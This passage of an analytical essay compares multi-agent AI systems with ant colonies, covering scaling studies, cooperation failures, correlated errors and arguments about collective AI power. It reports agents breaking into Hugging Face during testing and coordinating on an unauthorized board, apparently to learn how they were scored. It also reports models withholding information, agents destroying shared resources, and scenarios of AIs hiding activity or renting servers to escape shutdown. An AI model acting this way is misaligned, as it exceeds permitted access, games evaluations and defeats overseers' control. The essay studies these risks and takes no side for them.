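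The group also used far more computing. Use of a language model is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and differences in the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic found that a single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and the multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a group typically uses almost four times as many as one agent. Anthropic's comparison can't show how much of the gain came from organization and how much from the extra tokens.

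Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure that separates the two, which they call collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Here Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best that one agent can do with the same resources. Working together improves performance only if Γ is greater than 1. Anthropic's result gives a ratio of 1.9, but this is not Γ because the budgets differed.

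In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organization, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They gave every system the same prompts and tools, and about the same reasoning budget on average. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. One had an orchestrator, one had peers that debated, and a hybrid had both. In the fourth kind, called "independent," agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

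| Task | One agent's score | Best group reported | Worst group reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (orchestrator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (orchestrator) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
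| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +81% in financial analysis means the group scored 63% and the single agent 35%. The average effect across all tasks and kinds of group was −0.3%.

Records of the agents' work suggest why results differed so much between tasks. In financial analysis, one helper could study the news, another a company's filings and a third its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, which involve making objects in a video game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which the others could already see. The extra messages used some of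 the group's budget without saving any work.

Communication was expensive in general. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, groups with an orchestrator or debating peers took 26 to 28, and hybrid groups took 44. Per token, the single agent had about three to five times as many successes as the groups that communicated. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T to the number of agents n:

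T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If the total budget is fixed, each agent soon has little left for its own work as the team grows. The estimate for ten is an extrapolation, because teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, the weaker of two Google models did best in teams of seven, while the stronger one gained little from orchestrated teams larger than five.

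### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that predicts when a group will help. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents depends on P, which is how far the single agent's score lies above or below the average, measured in standard deviations:

benefit of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 · P

The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Agents that score below this on their own tend to do better in a group, and those that score above it tend to do worse. The journal version is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

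The direction of the rule makes sense, since an agent that already solves most tasks has less to gain from help. The 45% figure is much less certain. The 0.040 estimate has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, which on its own would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above. The 0.236 estimate was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all their data coming from only six sets of tasks.

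They checked the rule on the 16 combinations of a model with either the command-line or the bug-fixing tasks, and it predicted the direction of the effect in 15. But they had derived the rule partly from these same combinations, and each check used only 20 tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated checks of that size and found that only about 4% would match the rule so well even if it were true.

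Yang and Shi also tested the rule in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A language model played the customer, and the agent had to follow a written policy and make the right changes to the company's records or the customer's phone. The group had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a helper that worked with the database and an adviser on policy, all running the same model. Yang and Shi fixed their plan in advance and simulated about 7,950 conversations with six models. They first measured how many tokens the single agent wrote, then let the group write up to four times as many as the single agent had in one of its higher-token conversations.

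The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Overall, the single agent succeeded in 70% of conversations and the group in 39%. In two combinations the single agent scored below 45%, so under the rule the group should have done better, but it did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in these cases, the group at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

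About a third of the group's conversations ended because the group ran out of budget. The adviser should at least have prevented forbidden changes to customers' records, but the number of conversations with such changes fell only from 55 to 43, which could be chance. To see whether the extra planning or the division of work had caused the losses, Yang and Shi had one agent do the same planning and review alone. In one telephone test, that agent scored 36%, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the group.

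The group had a serious design flaw, though. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the tools that its helper used, and the helper carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator these descriptions raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the main experiment. Replacing the model that played the customer also turned the one tie into a 10-point gain for the group. The study is therefore good evidence against this design but weaker evidence against groups of agents in customer service generally.

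Other fair comparisons had similar results. Yang and Shi cite work by Tran and Kiela on questions that take several steps of reasoning, where one agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. They also cite Jwalapuram and colleagues, who found that multi-agent systems designed by software mostly did worse than a vote among five answers from one model, while costing up to ten times as much.

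Coding has been difficult for groups of agents. In its 2025 account, Anthropic wrote that most coding has fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at delegating to one another in real time. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reported that two models working together did worse than one alone. Most of the models in all these comparisons date from 2025 or are small, cheap versions. Companies have since released much stronger models, which might coordinate better but would also need less help if the 45% rule is right.

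### Poor teammates

A group can also fail because its members are bad at cooperating. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models solve mazes together. Each model saw only part of the maze, and the pair had no fixed rules for communicating. Models that solved the mazes well alone often did much worse in pairs, even when paired with copies of themselves. Letting the stronger partner make the first moves often helped.

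Greater ability doesn't make a model more cooperative. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in groups where agents lost nothing by helping each other and every agent was told to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. By automating one side of the communication, the researchers could distinguish agents that couldn't coordinate from those that could but didn't. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Clear rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of the less able models, and small rewards for sharing helped the ones that had withheld information.

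Both studies suggest that developers cannot assume models that score well alone will work well together. But simple changes partly fixed the failures, so they may reflect how companies train and instruct models more than what groups of copies could do.

### Errors among copies

Eleven ants that are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 75% of the time, but only if they judge independently. Copies of one model may be far from independent. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer 40% of questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each, all 11 copies will get those questions wrong, and their majority vote will still be right only 60% of the time.

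Averaging the estimates of AI copies does not reduce the error they all share, however many copies a developer runs. Likewise, averaging across many foraging ants does not remove the effect of a rainstorm that keeps them all at home.

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, measured how much averaging improves AI models' estimates. They gave 960 prompts to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight estimation problems. Five asked for rough estimates of large, uncertain quantities, and three used financial data disguised so that the models could not recall the answer. Combining estimates consistently reduced the error, whether the estimates came from one model or from all three. The largest reduction in average percentage error was 37 percentage points.

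The models also gave a range for each estimate, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors (correlations of 0.24 to 0.57). A program could therefore give more weight to estimates with narrower ranges, though the correlations are too weak to rely on. Eight problems are a small sample, and averaging suits numerical estimates particularly well because high guesses can cancel low ones, which doesn't happen with wrong steps in a plan.

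Mistakes can also pass from one agent to another. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and groups with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The difference in wrong answers was far smaller. Independent groups failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of 1.2.

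Groups in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made about 23% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. Agents under an orchestrator were also much less likely to overlook information they had seen earlier. But groups with checking succeeded at 45 to 48% of tasks, about the same as a single agent's 47%.

Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams of mixed models on web research. With an orchestrator, mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. When the members debated as peers, mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. Using models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors, since those models learn from much of the same text.

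Copies that talk to one another can also develop a shared preference that none of them had alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) tested agents in a game that rewards them for choosing the same option as their partner. Interaction sometimes strengthened a bias that individual agents already had, sometimes overrode it and sometimes created a new one. The outcome depended on the size of the group, but not in simple proportion to it. A developer who tests one copy, or even ten, may therefore be unable to predict what a thousand will settle on.

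### Hundreds of agents

Most of these comparisons involve fewer than ten agents. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents, all with the same model, prompt and tools, on question-answering, coding and planning tasks. They arranged the agents in different networks, including chains, trees and groups in which every agent could contact every other, and recorded more than 1.5 million interactions.

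They traced each piece of reasoning to see how much further work it set off, as other agents divided it into subtasks, revised it, contradicted it or merged it with something else. Most pieces led to little, and a few set off enormous cascades. The sizes followed a power law up to a cut-off, with an exponent α between 2 and 3, so the chance that a cascade reaches at least size x is roughly proportional to

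x^−(α − 1)

With α = 2.5, cascades above a given size are about 32 times (10^1.5) as common as cascades above ten times that size. If cascade sizes followed a bell curve, one ten times the average size would almost never occur.

A small minority of agents produced much of the reasoning, and their share grew with the size of the group. Venkatesh and Cui call these agents "intellectual elites", but they were no more able than the rest, because all the agents were copies of one model. Agents tended to build on claims that others had already built on, so an early advantage grew, much as the first scent on one branch of a bridge attracts more ants to it.

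As groups became larger, the agents produced more subtasks and disagreements but did not merge their results at the same rate. Venkatesh and Cui think this explains why adding agents often stops helping. They tested the idea with a program that made agents combine their results whenever merging fell too far behind new work. This improved success most where the imbalance had been greatest, which is better evidence for their explanation than the pattern alone. However, they gave larger groups larger sets of tasks, so the results don't show how much better 512 agents would do than eight on the same job.

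### Large groups at work in 2026

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described how about 50 AI workflows under one engineer had ported Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Porting suits a large group of agents unusually well, because the old version already specifies what each part should do, different agents can translate different files, and tests can show whether the new version behaves like the old one. Sumner's account is evidence that one person can direct many agents on such a job. It can't show how much the number of agents helped, because nobody ported Bun with a single agent for comparison. The account also comes from an interested party, since Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025.

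In September 2026 Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once, nearly 60 times as many as in Venkatesh and Cui's largest groups. This count does not show how many of the agents were working together, and agents on unrelated jobs need no coordination.

Agents have also organized on a large scale without being told to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test would score them.

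The incident is strong evidence that hundreds of AI agents can share information and work together on an effort that their developer did not plan. It is harder to say how much the number of agents contributed, because a few agents might have achieved the same result.

### Would a society of agents be more intelligent?

James Evans and colleagues made a broader case for collective AI in *Science* in 2026. They expect the next great advance to come from many interacting agents and people rather than from one enormous mind. People can solve problems together that none of them could solve alone, and they think agents that interact socially could do the same. They also point out that when a single reasoning model works through a hard problem, its text often resembles a debate among people who question and correct one another.

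This last observation can also support the opposite conclusion, because a single agent that can hold the debate by itself may get much of the benefit without exchanging messages with other agents. Yang and Shi's single agent, which planned and reviewed its own work, did at least as well as their group in all three tests where they tried it, though, like the group, it used several times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

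The network scientist Petter Holme replied in a short blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, which he calls "friendly chatter". He admires Evans's research but finds the argument hollow. He writes that human groups can also be collectively stupid, and that the falling returns on investment in academic science suggest that collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with group size. Perhaps collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancel out. If so, past generations built up the knowledge that AI models learned from, but neither people nor groups of agents would get much further at present.

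Holme says that nobody knows which of the two stories is right, and that researchers should find out before going further. He also thinks they should stop arguing from analogies with human society, though he admits that he has just used one himself. He argues that AI agents may not remain a model of people, because commercial or academic pressures may soon push their development in another direction.

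His advice favours experiments like those of Kim and colleagues, which test whether a group outperforms one agent with a similar budget. The results so far support Evans on tasks that divide into separate parts, such as financial analysis, and Holme on tasks where each step depends on the last. Neither side can conclude much from them about groups of thousands working for months, because nobody has compared such groups with a single agent.

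Holme also warns against trusting people who promise a breakthrough in which they have a vested interest. That warning fairly applies to the 90% gain and the figure of 30,000 agents, which both came from Anthropic. But Kim and many of his colleagues work at Google, which also sells AI models, and they reported that adding agents often makes results worse.

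## From colonies to copies of an AI model: what carries over

Holme's warning about analogies applies even more to ants than to people, because ants resemble AI agents less. Writers on AI still compare groups of copies with insect societies, and one can check their reasoning step by step.

### The argument and its holders

1. Ants and termites dominate much of the life on land.
2. Each ant or termite is simple, with a tiny brain and a small set of behaviours.
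3. Their organization explains why they dominate.
4. So coordination among many simple agents can rival the intelligence of individuals.
5. So power need not track individual intelligence, and many copies of an AI model could be powerful even if each copy is limited.

In *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), Edward O. Wilson described ants, termites and humans as social animals that had conquered the land, and credited advanced group life in both the insect and human cases. He also noted that the insects spread slowly enough for other species to adapt to them, while people spread too fast for that. The ecologist Rob Dunn, whom Gardels quotes in *One Day Robots May Be As Smart As Ants*, thinks social insects govern their own worlds more quietly than people do, but "collectively, they run them all the same".

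In his 2014 book on AI, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system in many general fields. Existing systems include today's companies and scientific communities, so this is a high standard. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, such a system is best at work that can be divided into parts, and it improves with more members or better organization.

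Holden Karnofsky argues from numbers alone in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He supposes that a company builds the first AI with roughly human skills around 2036, and that training it takes far more computing than running it. The company could then use its training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. His copies are no more capable than people, but they aren't simple like ants, so his argument doesn't depend on the comparison with ant colonies.

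Similar claims have become common since 2025. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone, much as a company can do things that no single employee can. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists very large groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organizations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that the collective advantages of AIs "have nothing to do with raw IQ", and said he was 25% confident in the essay's picture of future firms.

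### Do the steps hold?

Ants and termites dominate in mass and in their effects on soil and dead wood, but not in the sense of having power. Inferring an AI's power from the insects' mass therefore uses "dominance" in two different senses.

An ant is simple compared with a person. By the usual estimate, it has about 250,000 neurons and a person has about 86 billion. But a lone ant can compare two nests, learn to avoid a harmful leaf, and use her knowledge of the route to free a stuck load. A colony of a million ants has nearly three times as many neurons as one person but nothing like a person's abilities. Neurons within a human brain exchange signals through trillions of connections, whereas neurons in different ants affect each other only through scent, touch and vibration.

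Colony organization explains part of the insects' success. In the laboratory, peaceful pairs of Argentine ant nests raised more brood than hostile pairs. But ants and termites lived in colonies for tens of millions of years before they became common, and diet and human transport also helped them. Organization therefore probably made their other advantages more effective.

The step from there to rivalling individual intelligence is the weakest. Colonies outperform single ants at moving loads and at hard choices between nests, but people mostly did better than ants on the same puzzle. And much of what looks clever in a colony, such as the leafcutters' composting, evolved through natural selection and was not worked out by the ants, individually or as a group.

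Training shapes an AI model much as selection shaped ants. But selection acted on whole colonies, so it favored those whose workers worked well together, while developers have trained models mostly on what one copy does by itself. This may be one reason capable models often turn out to be poor teammates, and it would mean we can learn little from the ants' success about copies that nobody has trained to work as a group.

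Adding more minds is also different from speeding one up. *Superintelligence 5* compares the two on the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable group can, except that the group may have more varied knowledge. A colony also has an advantage over a single fast ant because its ants can be in many places at once.

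### The objection about control, and the reply

The main objection to the comparison is that ants don't control their own fate or ours. Dunn says that ants run their worlds but don't anticipate the future. People decide whether a forest full of colonies becomes a soybean field. Ants can be hard to eradicate, but no colony has ever planned how to deal with people.

The usual reply is that people also owe their power to organization. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what earlier people discovered and passed on, and from trade, banks and the internet, which let many people coordinate. Similarly, Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred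 thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his quickness. She concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to match what a whole society can do.

This reply is right about what people need, but it supports the case for ants less than it seems to. Alice and Bob have the same kind of brain, so comparing them shows what a society adds when individual ability stays roughly constant, but not what happens when ability differs. Ants have been organized for more than a hundred million years without accumulating knowledge, and a chimpanzee raised in Bob's house does not learn to run a bank. Individual ability seems to determine whether a group can accumulate knowledge at all, and the group's size and connectedness then determine how fast.

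If that is correct, copies of an AI model are like humans in this respect, because they can already read what people have written down. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people both at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. On her account, that would make them better able to compete with people than an argument from individual intelligence suggests.

### Why the last step points both ways

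People use the claim that power need not track intelligence to reach opposite conclusions about AI risk.

On the reassuring view, a very intelligent AI may not gain much power. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats, that Mensa is not a major force in the world, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for trustworthiness, which AI systems may lack. If their owners collect the income from their work, the systems do not grow richer by working.

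The alarming possibility is that AI could gain a lot of power without being very intelligent. Karnofsky argues that a population of AIs with ordinary human skills would be dangerous if it were large enough and acted together. He asks readers to imagine a huge number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. His argument assumes that the AIs coordinate against people, and he leaves the question of why they would for later essays.

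Ants support the alarming version more directly, because they show that animals can have large effects without much intelligence. The reassuring version depends on a different claim, that high intelligence isn't enough for influence. Ants aren't evidence for or against that claim, because none of them is highly intelligent. Elephants and apes are the relevant cases, but the evidence from them is mixed. Elephants do reshape savanna, though more through their size than their intelligence, and humans, the most intelligent apes, did end up in control.

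However, few people fear the ants' kind of influence from AI, because moving soil and removing fallen fruit are not steps towards a takeover. The ant case therefore gives some support to the idea that large numbers of limited agents could transform an economy or an ecosystem, perhaps without anybody intending it, but very little to the idea that they could defeat an opponent who plans.

Coordination among copies could also reduce some dangers. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software copies of human minds, which do not yet exist. He argued that competition would favour groups of copies whose members were willing to be deleted for the good of the group. In a seminar abstract, he compared these groups to social insects. A government could use billions of copies with the same loyalties as an unwavering police force, which might make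 tyranny permanent. But two governments that distrust each other could staff joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The inspectors would be allowed to send only short, public messages, and the teams would regularly return to a saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. This might make it possible to enforce treaties that cannot be verified today.

The disagreement between the two versions is therefore mainly about whether copies would act together, whether they could get money, machines and positions of trust, and how many of them there would be, and not about intelligence. A colony and a population of copies differ on each of these points, sometimes in opposite directions.

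### Individual ability

A single copy of a current AI model is far more capable than a single ant. It can write a program or find the flaw in a contract, and it brings that ability to any task. But the more a member can do alone, the less it can gain from working in a group. The results of the T-shaped puzzle and the tests of AI agents both fit this pattern.

Every worker ant can cut, carry, dig and bite with its own body, whereas a copy of an AI model needs a robot, a laboratory instrument or a cooperative person to move anything. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world may slow them down. If an experiment needs five days of thought and then five days for cells to grow, copies working at 100 times human speed would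 finish the thinking in 72 minutes, but the cells would still need five days, so the whole experiment would be only about twice as fast.

### Shared interests

Worker ants cooperate because they share genes and because their nestmates punish some kinds of cheating. Copies of an AI model have much more in common than nestmates do. Bostrom lists well-aligned goals as a benefit of duplicating a digital mind, and Patel expects that every employee of a firm staffed by copies would pursue only the firm's profit.

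Copies with the same weights (the numbers set by training) can still have different goals, though, because a copy's goals also depend on its instructions and on what it has read since it started. If one copy acts for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, they will bargain against each other. Even copies with identically worded goals can conflict if the goal refers to the copy itself. Copies that all aim to cure a disease are working towards the same outcome, but copies that each aim to finish their own task, or to keep themselves running, will compete when they need the same chips.

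Shulman saw that copies would drift apart as their experiences differed. He proposed starting each copy from a saved state that people had tested thoroughly, letting it work briefly and then replacing it with a fresh one. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that people or copies with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly, because they can disagree about how to get what they want or fail to tell one another what they know. He also thought that property, contracts and trade would give copies most of the same benefits more cheaply. He observed that strong loyalty is common in small groups and rare in large ones, both among species and in human organizations.

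Experiments with current models fit Hanson's doubts better than Shulman's hopes. Some agents have withheld information from partners even though they gained nothing by it. Training each agent to behave well may not be enough. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default", and cites agents that harmed other agents or destroyed shared resources to get materials faster. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, hundreds of agents did work together without orders.

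On balance, AI copies have a better starting point for cooperation than ants, because they don't compete to reproduce, and that competition causes most of the conflict in a colony. But copies have only a short and uneven record of cooperation, compared with the very long record of insect colonies.

### Communication

Copies can tell each other far more than ants can. An ant's scent trail carries little beyond a direction and a rough measure of how many ants have reinforced it, while a copy can send another copy a plan, the reasons for it and the data. Patel expects future copies to exchange their internal states directly, without putting them into words, and so to avoid nearly all misunderstanding. But he suggests in a footnote that copies may do better if they still have to put their thoughts into a few words, because this forces the sender to work out what matters.

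Ants communicate with much less effort than AI agents do. A mark on the ground takes almost no effort to make, and an ant responds only to marks she walks across, so a colony can grow from a hundred workers to a hundred thousand without any ant having more information to process. AI agents read every message they receive in full, which uses up a limited budget, and the number of turns they need rises faster than the number of agents. Copies that work through shared files can avoid some of this overhead. For now, AI copies are better than ants at explaining something complicated but worse at coordinating in very large numbers.

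### Cost and speed of reproduction

An ant colony takes weeks to raise and feed a new worker, and may need years before it produces queens. Anyone with a model's weights and an available chip can start another copy within minutes, with all the skills of the original. A population of copies can therefore grow far faster than an ant colony, and the gap is likely to widen.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year, through better chips and more efficient programs. After n years it is

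cost = starting cost / 4ⁿ

If the cost of running AI kept falling fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and a little under $1,000 after ten. If spending on chips also kept growing as it has, the number of copies the world can run would grow about 10-billion-fold in a decade. They regard the fourfold figure as conservative, but it rests on a few years of data. They also note that the number of copies might grow more slowly, because more advanced models may need much more computing per copy and companies may use new chips for research instead.

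A population of several hundred million copies, as in Karnofsky's example, is still a projection. It would be about ten thousand times as many as the 30,000 agents Anthropic reported in September 2026. Unlike an ant colony, which grows by gathering more food, a population of copies cannot obtain its own resources and grows when somebody pays for more machines.

### Speed of change

Ants change mainly through natural selection, which needs generations of colonies. A developer can replace a model with a better one and have every copy switch within a day. Developers can also run experiments on copies that nobody can run on people. Shulman imagined teaching thousands of copies of the same mind by different methods, testing them all and using the best one as the template for the next generation. Patel, drawing on the essayist Gwern Branwen, makes a similar point about companies. A successful firm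 cannot reproduce, because its habits and know-how depend on particular people, but a firm made of software could copy itself whole.

Combining what individual copies learn is difficult. A copy's discoveries are lost unless the copy writes them down or the developer trains the next version on them. Patel expects a central model to keep absorbing what its copies learn. Hanson doubts this will be easy, since there may be no simple way to merge copies that have adapted to different jobs, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a copy specialized for it. He also expects a population built from one version to innovate less.

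Even so, copies are much better placed than ants. People currently have more say than the copies over which changes happen. That could change as AI systems take over more of the research that produces their successors.

### Variety and shared weaknesses

Uniformity is a danger for colonies as well as for copies, since genetic variety helps some colonies resist disease.

Copies of an AI model are more alike than any nestmates, so a hidden instruction on a web page that tricks one copy into leaking a password will probably trick many others. Copies will probably share honest mistakes too. An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, recommends the carpenter ant *Camponotus sanctus* as a model for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It reports that a single ant picks the wrong nest 43% of the time while colonies choose correctly up to 95% of the time,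 though it gives no source. If the ants simply took a majority vote, they would need about 135 independent judgments to reach 95%. Copies that share their mistakes could not reach it by voting. The essay also acknowledges that colonies evolved to survive and not to be ethical, which greatly weakens its case for using them as a model for alignment.

Running many copies of the same model also concentrates power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of a few top models, about ten minds will decide almost everything. A mistake in one model's values would then appear in a million copies.

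A developer that finds a flaw, however, can correct it in every copy at once, which no colony can do. Testers can also learn a good deal about the other copies by studying one, although groups sometimes develop preferences that no copy shows alone.

### Dependence on human infrastructure

Copies are much worse placed than ants to survive without people. Wild ants need nothing from people, and Dunn expects that social insects would thrive as rulers for a while if humanity disappeared. Copies would stop within days or weeks, when the power stations did. They need chips from a few factories, electricity, cooling and technicians, and the companies that run them can turn them off.

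Karnofsky does not find this very comforting. He suggests that AIs could persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or could hide their activity on a company's own machines while appearing to do their jobs. He calls these scenarios speculative, and each requires large numbers of copies to keep a plan secret for a long time from the people watching them. His stronger point is that companies would give AIs most of their power anyway, by running huge numbers of copies and connecting them to factories, finance and weapons for profit.

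The ability to shut copies down is therefore most useful while a company can do without them for a week. Shutting them down also requires knowing where they are. Pest controllers have eradicated invasive ants when they could identify the boundaries of the infestation. A company can list the copies on its own servers, but someone who steals a model's weights can run it on any suitable machine, and no one else knows where it is.
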